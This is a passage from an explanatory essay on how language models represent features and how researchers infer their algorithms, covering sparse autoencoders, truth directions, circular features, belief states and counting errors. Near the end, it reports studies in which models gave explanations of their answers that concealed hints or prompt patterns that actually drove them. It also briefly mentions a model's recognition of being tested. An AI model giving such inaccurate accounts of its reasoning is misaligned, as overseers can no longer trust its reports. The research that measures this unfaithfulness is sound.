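- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's arrow and adding the results. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A non-linear function then replaces the negative readings with zero, which gives the correct values of 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

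If A and B are both present, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.866). The readings are now 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, so the network detects the right features but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. If three features each appear independently in 1% of tokens, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of tokens, compared with half of all tokens if each appears half the time. Many properties of text are rare enough, and a space with thousands of dimensions can hold vast numbers of nearly perpendicular directions. Kelly cites a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, from which researchers extracted more than 4,000 interpretable features.

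The example also shows why neurons are poor units of analysis. The first number in the activation changes when any of the three features appears, so its value alone does not show which feature is present.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to infer a language model's arrows from its activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. The encoder takes an activation and assigns a strength to each feature in a large dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's arrow by that strength and adds the results to reconstruct the activation.

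Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained such networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Training minimised the average of this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The strength of feature i is fᵢ, which cannot be negative, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its arrow. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the use of features, so that only a few are active for any token. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

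Minimising this loss does not always recover the features the network uses. Suppose the activation is (0.5, 0.866), the sum of A and B. A dictionary that contains A and B needs both at strength 1 to reconstruct it perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single arrow at (0.5, 0.866) also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a penalty of λ. If A and B usually occur together, training will favour the merged feature, even if later layers use A and B differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that, without further assumptions, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

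Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. Each used fewer than 300 features per token on average and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working features. The features generally did not correspond to individual neurons. For 82% of those in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

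One feature responded to errors in computer code, including a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team set this feature to a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the error.

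Another feature responded to functions that add, including functions that add only by calling another function. Forcing this feature on made the model give 3 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2, and write in its explanation that the function returns a sum. The feature therefore affects which operation the model attributes to the code, as well as which words the model tends to write.

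These interventions are good evidence that the model can use the features. But the team often set a feature to several times the highest value they had observed, and a feature may affect the model differently at such extreme values than it does in ordinary text.

### What the dictionaries say about richness

Templeton and colleagues found a regularity that bears on Kelly's requirement about richness. They checked whether concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, and compared the results with how often each concept's name appeared in text. In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency reached a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, this threshold was somewhat less than one in 12 million.

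This rule is quantitative and holds across several kinds of concept, but it may describe the dictionaries more than the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model may combine several features to represent a borough, or the dictionary may have missed a feature that the model has. The dictionaries were also trained on text similar to the model's training data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency on the model from its effect on the dictionary.

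Kelly puts more weight on features for patterns that people do not normally name. Kelly lists four and credits them all to Templeton and colleagues: something being corrected, the second item in a list, a statement that contradicts an earlier claim, and text about geographic movement. The main text of *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes features that respond to particular positions in a list, whatever the items are, but does not discuss the other three patterns. The citation therefore gives clear support only for the list example, though dictionaries with millions of features may well contain the others.

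Kelly's argument does not depend on these examples. Nobody labelled the code errors in the model's training text either, and the team tested the code-error feature with interventions. It is harder to show that models have many features that people have no concept for, because researchers can report a feature only after finding words for it.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If dictionaries reveal the true units of a model's computation, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, with only the random starting weights different. They matched the features of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. They counted two matched features as shared if their directions had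 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45°) in both the encoder and the decoder. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart.

Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for a small Pythia model shared only 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear interpretations. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

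Overlap was higher with longer training, with smaller dictionaries and with the kind of penalty in the formula above. It was lower with TopK, a popular alternative that sets all but a fixed number of the strongest features to zero for each token. Paulo and Belrose conclude, and Kelly accepts, that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a list of the features a model truly uses.

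Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words, while stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings.

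The team repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic methods still produced plausible explanations for many of the features, but the share of stable features fell sharply. The share of stable features therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which plausible explanations could not do.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different ways of dividing the same region. In the plane from the first example, one dictionary might place its three arrows at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane. But each arrow is 60° from the nearest arrow in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two dictionaries share no features.

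They tested this idea on artificial activations with 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions in a space of 32 dimensions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different starting weights recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also approximated the unstable features in other dictionaries well. This is weaker evidence than the artificial case. By the team's measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, and two subspaces that large will overlap a great deal anyway. The team also acknowledges that other causes may produce some of the instability.

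If the explanation is right, a theory can still make definite claims about a model's representations, but for part of the activity those claims have to be about subspaces. There would be no fact about which individual directions in the plane the model really has.

### Truth directions

Finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it. Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Hu and colleagues point out that networks can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy does not reliably indicate how much the information affects the network's behaviour.

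A feature can strongly affect a model's answer without being among the most active. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set each active feature to zero in turn. Features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers had the largest effects on the answer, "Sacramento". But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

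Kelly's main example of an abstract property is truth. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They found a direction in the activations that separated the true statements from the false ones, and probes trained on one topic often worked on others. Moving the activations along this direction made the models more likely to treat false statements as true, or true ones as false.

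They compared different ways of finding the direction, including subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and fitting a standard classifier. These two methods were about equally good at identifying true statements, but intervening along the difference between the averages affected the models' answers more. So two directions can be equally good for decoding a property even though the model depends more on one of them.

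Other tests support a narrower claim. Earlier in 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had found that two existing kinds of truth probe failed on negated statements such as "Paris is not in France". In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed, as an explanation, that models represent truth along at least two dimensions. One direction separates true statements from false ones in general, and the other reverses when the statement contains a negation.

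A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this misleads a probe:

| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|
| True, no negation | 1 | 1.5 |
| False, no negation | −1 | −1.5 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1.5 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1.5 |

For statements without negation, subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones gives a probe that points along (1, 1.5). Its score for a true negated statement is 1 × 1 − 1.5 × 1.5 = −1.25, so it classifies the statement as false. If the training examples include as many negated statements as statements without negation, the second direction cancels out and the probe works for all four kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues found this arrangement in several families of models.

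The experiments indicate that, for simple factual statements, models encode a direction that closely tracks truth, and that changing it changes their judgements of those statements. Kelly concludes more broadly that a model represents truth as an abstract property that researchers can manipulate independently of content. The experiments do not show that a model uses this direction when it writes an ordinary paragraph, which a theory would have to predict to meet Kelly's requirement on the use of representations.

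Researchers have no rule for when such interventions work. Templeton and colleagues built directions by subtracting activations for a few contrasting prompts. Most of these directions failed to change Claude 3 Sonnet's behaviour as intended, even where a dictionary feature succeeded. However, a single pair of prompts was enough to find the direction for Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.

### Curved features

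Each feature described so far is a direction, and its strength shows how much of a property is present. This suits "the text is in French" but not the days of the week. If the days lay along a straight line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours.

Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months of the year as points on another. They argued that each circle is a single two-dimensional feature, because it does not break down into two separate properties that are meaningful on their own.

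They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The days are about 51° apart, so a model could answer by turning 103° from Monday to Wednesday. When they changed the position on the circle to that of another day in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the answers tended to change to match. GPT-2 also had the circles but usually got such questions wrong, so a model can have a suitable representation without a procedure that uses it for the task.

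In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a more elaborate case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model must count the characters since the last break, although it reads tokens of varying length. If lines hold 80 characters and the current one has 74, an eight-letter word will not fit, so the model should predict a break.

The team found that the model encodes the count as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. The winding keeps neighbouring counts, such as 74 and 75, clearly apart in a small space. A straight line would have to be very long to do the same, and a separate direction for every possible count would take up more than a hundred dimensions.

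Attention heads compute the remaining space by rotating the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the count is a certain distance short of the width. The model then represents the remaining space and the next word's length along different directions, and a single straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not. Intervening on the count changed the predicted line breaks, which is evidence that the model uses the curve.

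A sparse autoencoder describes the same curve as a series of features, each active over a range of counts. That description is accurate, but the curve is the better unit for describing the algorithm here. Rotating the curve is one operation on the whole representation, whereas a list of features needs a separate connection for each pair of ranges. Templeton and colleagues had already considered it plausible that some features are shapes with more than one dimension.

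### From word counts to circles

In 2026, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues showed that, for a class of simple models, the circles can be predicted from a symmetry in how often words occur together in the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. March and April are roughly as likely to occur together as September and October, and both pairs are more likely than March and September.

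Their mathematical results concern word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector. Training adjusts the vectors so that the product of two words' vectors reflects how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance. This product is the same multiply-and-add operation used to read a feature in superposition.

Four seasons are enough to show why this gives a circle. Suppose the score for two seasons is 3 if they are the same, 2 if they are neighbours and 1 if they are opposite. The scores have an average of 2, and subtracting it leaves 1, 0 and −1. The model now needs four vectors whose products have these values, and four points on a circle do exactly that:

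- spring = (1, 0)
- summer = (0, 1)
- autumn = (−1, 0)
- winter = (0, −1)

Spring times spring is 1, spring times summer is 0, and spring times autumn is −1. The seasons form a circle because the scores depend only on the interval between seasons and repeat after a full year, not because the model's design specifies a circle.

For the 12 months, any symmetrical pattern of this kind is a sum of waves. If d is the number of months between two names, the score is:

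score(d) = a₀ + a₁ cos(30° × d) + a₂ cos(60° × d) + … + a₆ cos(180° × d)

Each wave corresponds to an arrangement of the months. The a₁ term is the product of points that go round a circle once a year, and the a₂ term is the product of points that go round it twice. If the score falls smoothly as months get further apart, a₁ is the largest of the terms that vary with d, so a model with room for only two dimensions besides the average will learn the simple circle. With more dimensions, it can add the faster waves, which make the circle ripple.

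A similar argument applies to quantities that do not repeat. Nearby years also occur together more often than distant ones, but 1900 and 2000 are not neighbours, so the waves combine into an open curve. Karkada and colleagues also applied the theory to the positions of cities, where it explains why a probe can read latitude and longitude from a model's activations.

In their most informative test, the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together. The circle survived, so it did not depend only on those pairs. Their explanation is that the season also affects how often many other words occur. In much of English text, "snow" occurs more often near January and February, and "beach" near July and August. The order of the year can therefore still be recovered from how often each month occurs near such words.

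Other researchers had already found the circles, but the theory derives their shape from measured word counts and explains which changes to the text would leave it intact. The proofs apply to word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues also found that the predicted shapes matched the activations of large language models, but nobody has proved that training a transformer must produce them. A word embedding has only one vector for "May", while a transformer's activation for it also depends on the sentence, which can use the word as a month, a name or a verb.

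This is some of the best evidence on Kelly's requirement about richness, because it derives a particular form of representation from the training text. It also weakens Kelly's claim that the sequence-model account does not explain such structures, since word-pair statistics are enough to derive them. The circle of months, like the linear map of geography, is therefore poor evidence for representational compression.

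### Belief states

Word counts ignore order, but a language model has to keep track of what has happened so far in a text. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues derived what a network should represent when it predicts sequences from a source they knew exactly.

They used hidden Markov processes, which are always in one of several hidden states. At each step the process produces a token, with probabilities that depend on the state, and may move to a new state. An observer who sees only the tokens cannot be sure of the state. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, with Bayes' rule after every token.

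Take a process with three states, 1, 2 and 3. State 1 produces the token "a" with probability 0.8, while the other two produce it with probability 0.1. At the start, the observer gives each state a probability of one third, and then sees "a". Bayes' rule multiplies each state's probability by its probability of producing "a":

- state 1: 0.333 × 0.8 = 0.267
- state 2: 0.333 × 0.1 = 0.033
- state 3: 0.333 × 0.1 = 0.033

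These add up to 0.333. Dividing by that total gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the process then stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05, the new probability of state 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.73. The other two states have probability 0.135 each. The chance that the next token is also "a" is therefore 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 61%.

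We can draw every belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about a different state. The observer's belief starts in the centre and moves towards the first corner after the observer sees "a". Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences gives a pattern that depends on the process. For one process that Shai and colleagues studied, the pattern is a fractal, which contains smaller copies of itself.

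The team calculated this pattern first and then trained a small transformer only to predict the next token, without using the hidden states. They looked for a fixed linear map from its residual stream to the beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern became sharper during training.

Another experiment showed that the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. It used a process that generates two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that the beliefs were not all present in the last layer, which only has to provide the immediate prediction. They recovered them by combining activations from several layers.

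This is a riskier prediction than the circle of months, because nobody would expect a fractal in a transformer's activations without the theory. But the evidence comes mainly from decoding, so it shows more clearly that the beliefs are present than how later layers use them. The theory also specifies which beliefs the network should represent after each token, but not how the network computes them. An observer applying Bayes' rule processes one token after another, while a transformer's attention heads read all the earlier tokens at once, so the network must reach the same beliefs by a different procedure.

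The 2024 experiments used small transformers and processes with a few hidden states. For ordinary text, nobody can list the hidden states, which would have to include the topic, the writer's intentions and the facts of the story. Without that list, researchers cannot calculate the pattern the theory predicts for a large model and compare it with the activations. They can test the theory on large models only piece by piece, in passages where a few known possibilities determine what comes next.

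### Convergence across models

If the training data determine the shape of a model's representations, models trained separately on similar data should have similar representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for a stronger claim, which they called the platonic representation hypothesis. They think models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world as the models improve, even when some train on text and others on images.

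They compared models by their nearest neighbours. For a set of captioned images, they gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then found the ten items closest to each item in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common, so models that share two out of ten on average score 0.2. With 1,000 items, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

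Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with vision models. But the highest scores were only around 0.16, and Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Larger models can score higher even if their representations have nothing in common. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the best score tends to be higher for deeper models by chance alone. Some measures also rise with the number of dimensions when few items are compared.

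To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the score each time. They counted as agreement only the amount by which the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared for measures that compare the overall geometry of two representations. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

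A general theory of shapes would need more than matching nearest neighbours. A circle of months depends on the distances between all 12, and a list of nearest neighbours fixes only their order. These comparisons also mix thousands of unrelated images and captions, whereas the derivation from word counts applies to small families of words with a known symmetry. Two language models could both have the circle and still arrange most other concepts differently. The derivation also predicts that models trained on texts with different word counts should have different shapes for exactly the words whose counts differ.

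Even identical shapes would leave the procedure open, since the clock and pizza algorithms both start from the same circle of numbers.

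## Behavioural experiments as evidence about algorithms

Researchers can examine a model's internals only if they have its weights, which the developers of many leading models keep private. Outsiders can study only the outputs of those models. Psychologists have long been in the same position with people, and they have found ways to infer mental procedures from how long people take on a task, which mistakes they make and which things they treat as alike.

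### Clues from outside

People are quicker to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly. A classic explanation is that memory links "canary" directly to singing but links it to flying only through "bird", which adds a step. Ku and colleagues propose adapting such experiments to language models. A model's response times are of little use because it does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, but its errors and judgements are easy to collect.

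Similarity judgements can reveal how a system represents a set of things. Researchers ask how alike each pair is, and a computer arranges the things in space so that similar ones are close together. People judge two musical notes to be less alike as the interval between them grows, except that notes an octave apart seem similar again. These judgements produce a helix, with notes an octave apart on neighbouring turns. GPT-3's judgements also produced a helix, although it had learned about music only from text. The model may represent pitch this way, or it may have relied on what people write about octaves.

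Indirect questions can reveal associations that direct ones don't. GPT-4 warned against stereotypes when researchers asked whether women are bad at management, but when they asked it to match words with "Julia" or "Ben", it often matched "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "office" and "salary" with Ben.

### Serial and parallel processing

Ku and colleagues' most detailed example concerns whether a system processes several objects one at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel). Parallel processing is faster, but objects that share features can interfere with one another. Suppose a picture contains a red square and a blue circle. A system that registers both colours and both shapes together has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape, and it may report a red circle. Psychologists call this mistake an illusory conjunction, and it should happen more often when objects share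 more features. A serial system avoids most of this interference.

Experimenters looked for these effects in vision-language models, which are usually language models with an added system for encoding images. The models were very accurate at finding a target with a distinctive feature, such as a red shape among blue ones. When only a combination of features distinguished the target, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, their accuracy fell as the number of other objects grew. The models also made errors resembling illusory conjunctions, at rates the experimenters could predict from how much the objects' features might interfere. And like people who see a picture too briefly to count, the models could reliably judge how many objects there were only when there were few. Ku and colleagues take these results as signs that the models encode features separately and process objects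 in parallel.

The drop in accuracy as objects are added is the weakest part of this evidence, because a serial process would show it too. If it handled each object with 98% accuracy, it would get through 20 objects without a mistake only 67% of the time. Illusory conjunctions are more informative, because a system that finished with one object before starting the next would be unlikely to mix up their features.

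Newer counting data do not settle the matter. In *CountQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact number for 60% of images with one to five objects, 44% with six to ten, 39% with 11 to 20 and 14% with more than 50. *CountQA* attributes the decline to a weakness in serial counting, whereas Ku and colleagues cite a similar limit as a sign of parallel processing.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

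Researchers can also predict errors without any hypothesis about the procedure. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), started from the fact that pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to likely text. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises:

P(input | output) × P(output)

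P(output) is how likely the output is in general, and P(input | output) is how well that output fits the input. If a task has only one right answer, every other output should have a fit of zero, and P(output) should make no difference. But a trained model estimates fit imperfectly, so it gives some wrong answers a fit above zero and can produce one of them if it is common enough.

For example, suppose a model has to count a list of 29 letters and estimates the fit at 0.6 for "29" and 0.3 for "30". If "30" is five times as common in text, it scores 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and "29" scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model answers "30". If the list has 30 letters and the fits are reversed, "30" scores 3 and "29" scores 0.3, so the model answers correctly. The model should therefore be much better at counting 30 letters than 29, as GPT-4 was, with an accuracy of 97% for 30 and 17% for 29.

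The team found the same effect in other tasks. In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its mistakes also tended towards likely text. For example, GPT-4 wrote "changed" where the correct answer was that names were "chanted for security reasons".

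Common tasks were also easier than rare ones. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common in web text, but less than 3% for every other shift. The general rule of moving each letter back works for any shift, so this pattern is evidence that GPT-4 did not apply it reliably. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests its procedure was more general.

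The theory also predicted that input probability would matter less than output probability. A model can often handle an unfamiliar input by generalising from similar ones, but output probability matters whenever the model's answer is uncertain. In most tasks, input probability had little or no effect. The exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, which a model can do only if those people appeared in its training data.

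### How much of the effect remains

These experiments used GPT-4 and other models of its time, without extended reasoning. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The effect of task frequency was much weaker, and in some tasks it appeared only when the researchers made the problems harder.

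OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens, which served as a kind of reaction time. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy. But it used far more tokens on the second-letter task, which is rarer, and this suggests a difference in difficulty that accuracy did not show.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, on messages encoded with a shift of three. It decoded every message in ordinary English but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. They suggest that the model had memorised how some English words look in that cipher. Like McCoy and colleagues' explanation, this one depends on what is common in the training text.

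By 2026, some models could reliably count short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion weights made almost no mistakes on sequences of up to 20 items. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on increasingly long strings of identical items. Wherever a limit could be measured, the model lost count abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond a model's limit, answers that were wrong by more than ten clustered on round numbers.

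Round numbers are common in text, so current models may still favour likely answers once a task exceeds their limits. But the two 2026 studies cannot show how strong this effect now is, because neither compares likely and unlikely answers to otherwise similar questions, as McCoy and colleagues did.

### A baseline for a middle-level theory

McCoy and colleagues' account predicts that a model will count to 30 more reliably than to 29. It relies only on the training objective, the statistics of text and the assumption that a model's estimates are imperfect. A middle-level theory is therefore worth having only if it predicts something that this simpler account does not.

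Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, found errors that could serve as a test. They gave seven open models the same lists of 3 to 15 items to count. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of 10 correctly every time but lists of 11 only 5% of the time. Like Gemma 2 27B, it often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. Llama 3.1 70B usually undercounted, while OLMo 2 32B's mistakes clustered on a few mid-range numbers, most often 11.

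These models all learned to predict the next token, so the objective alone does not explain why they make different mistakes. The frequency of numbers in text might explain why Qwen outputs 12 instead of 11, but probably not why OLMo's most common wrong answer is 11. Differences in training might explain why the models' mistakes differ, and a theory could prove useful by predicting from those differences which errors a new model will make.

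Dai and Fan also found that 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its limit were exactly 100 too low. The last digit of its answers stayed correct, which suggests that the model can lose a hundred while keeping the rest of the count. To check whether it dropped the hundred when writing the number, they asked for answers in English words, and 31 of 62 errors were again exactly 100 too low. This makes a slip in writing the final answer unlikely, although the model may have made the mistake in its written reasoning.

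An account based on the objective can also be too flexible. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, complains that when such an account of human behaviour fails, theorists can revise their assumptions about the goal or the environment until it fits. McCoy and colleagues reduced this risk by deriving several predictions from one analysis, including the weak effect of input probability. Their explanation of the o1 results is less constrained. They say that o1 improved because it was trained for reasoning, and that it is still sensitive to probability because it was trained on next-token prediction, but this explanation could also have fit a larger or smaller effect.

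### Different procedures with the same behaviour

Behaviour can rule out some procedures but often leaves several that fit. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people think with mental pictures or sentence-like descriptions. People take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same object when one is turned further from the other, as if they were rotating a picture in their minds. John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute, because a theory based on descriptions can predict the same times if it assumes a suitable process, such as updating a description of the object a few degrees at a time.

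James Townsend showed that serial and parallel processes can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose someone has to check four letters. A serial process that spends 50 milliseconds on each letter takes 200 milliseconds. A parallel process that divides its capacity among the four letters works on each at a quarter of the speed, so it also takes 200 milliseconds. With six letters, both take 300 milliseconds.

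In a 1990 paper, Townsend stressed that better experiments can often distinguish a serial process from a parallel one. If the task is to find any vowel and all four letters are vowels, the serial process can stop after 50 milliseconds, while the parallel process still needs 200.

Research on how people compare two-digit numbers developed in a similar way. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) notes that reaction times jump at the boundaries between decades, so people do not simply compare overall size. Psychologists first proposed that people compare the digits one after another, but later evidence favoured the idea that they process tens and units in parallel.

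The ambiguity is at least as great for language models, since formal results show that several algorithms can fit the evidence even when researchers can intervene inside a network. Human-like behaviour also doesn't show that a model uses a human procedure. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reports this objection from several critics of its proposal to use language models in the study of language.

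Two models can also produce very similar output but differ internally. In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared how GPT-2 and a small Pythia model predict the last word of a sentence. The probabilities the two models gave to words people had suggested had a correlation of 0.92. The researchers then applied each model's final conversion step to its earlier layers to see what it would have predicted there. In Pythia, the suggested words became more probable gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 their probability changed sharply at the end.

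This does not prove that the models use different algorithms. Pythia uses separate tables of weights to read tokens and to produce predictions, while GPT-2 uses one table for both, so the same conversion step may be more misleading for one model's early layers than for the other's.

### What internal measurements add

A wrong count could mean that a model never formed the right number, or that it formed the number but failed to output it. Ait Hou and colleagues used probes to distinguish these cases. When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe of their activations still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The failure therefore seems to occur after the model has formed the right count.

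They also tested whether the same error has the same cause in different models. Multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5 corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. This suggests that the error arises differently in the two families. In one wider test on Qwen, however, the change corrected 84 answers and made 182 correct ones wrong. Another intervention shifted answers in both families, with similar damage. The experiment is better evidence that a fix for one model may not work in another than that the models count by different algorithms.

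A probe alone can also mislead about where a model uses the count. Dai and Fan could read the count from the final token's activations in six open models, but changing it there almost never changed the answer. Changing it in the middle layers, across the positions of the counted items, changed the answer in three of the six. At least those three models had evidently used the count before the final token.

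### Written reasoning as an account of the algorithm

A reasoning model's written steps look like a description of its procedure, which psychologists otherwise have to infer. Sometimes the steps are part of the procedure. Three of the models Dai and Fan tested could follow chains of pointers, where each item names the next, at up to several times the length at which they lost count of identical items. In a chain, the models could write down where they were and find that place again, which is impossible when every item looks the same. Dai and Fan also compared counting in 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in the counting limit was zero.

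Writing out steps can also make models perform worse. Ku and colleagues describe experiments on tasks that people do worse at when they think aloud, such as recognising faces and learning categories that have exceptions. Models also did worse on these tasks when they wrote out their reasoning. If the written steps only described a computation that would have happened anyway, writing them should have made no difference.

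But the steps a model writes out need not be the ones that produce its answer. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a table showing how each letter translates and then to encode or decode a message. For messages of nonsense words, every table they could read was correct, yet the model got at most 6% of the messages entirely right. Depending on the shift, between 25% and 43% of the characters were wrong, too many to be occasional slips in using a correct table.

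Other experiments test whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". Models then chose "A" more often for new questions, even when "A" was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

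A model's explanation after the fact can be wrong in the same way. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one. But its attribution graph showed separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether an answer depends on the written steps. The experimenters cut off a chain of reasoning at different points and measure the probability the model then assigns to each answer. If the model already assigns a high probability to its final answer after the first few lines, the remaining steps probably did little to produce it.

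Written reasoning is still useful as behavioural data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 usually defines its goal first, then breaks the problem into parts and solves them, and that its correct reasoning chains tend to be shorter than its incorrect ones. A theory could explain such regularities. But even when every written step contributes to the answer, the text describes the procedure in no more detail than those steps. A model that writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry the 1" may be adding two longer numbers column by column, but the text does not show how its network produced the 15.
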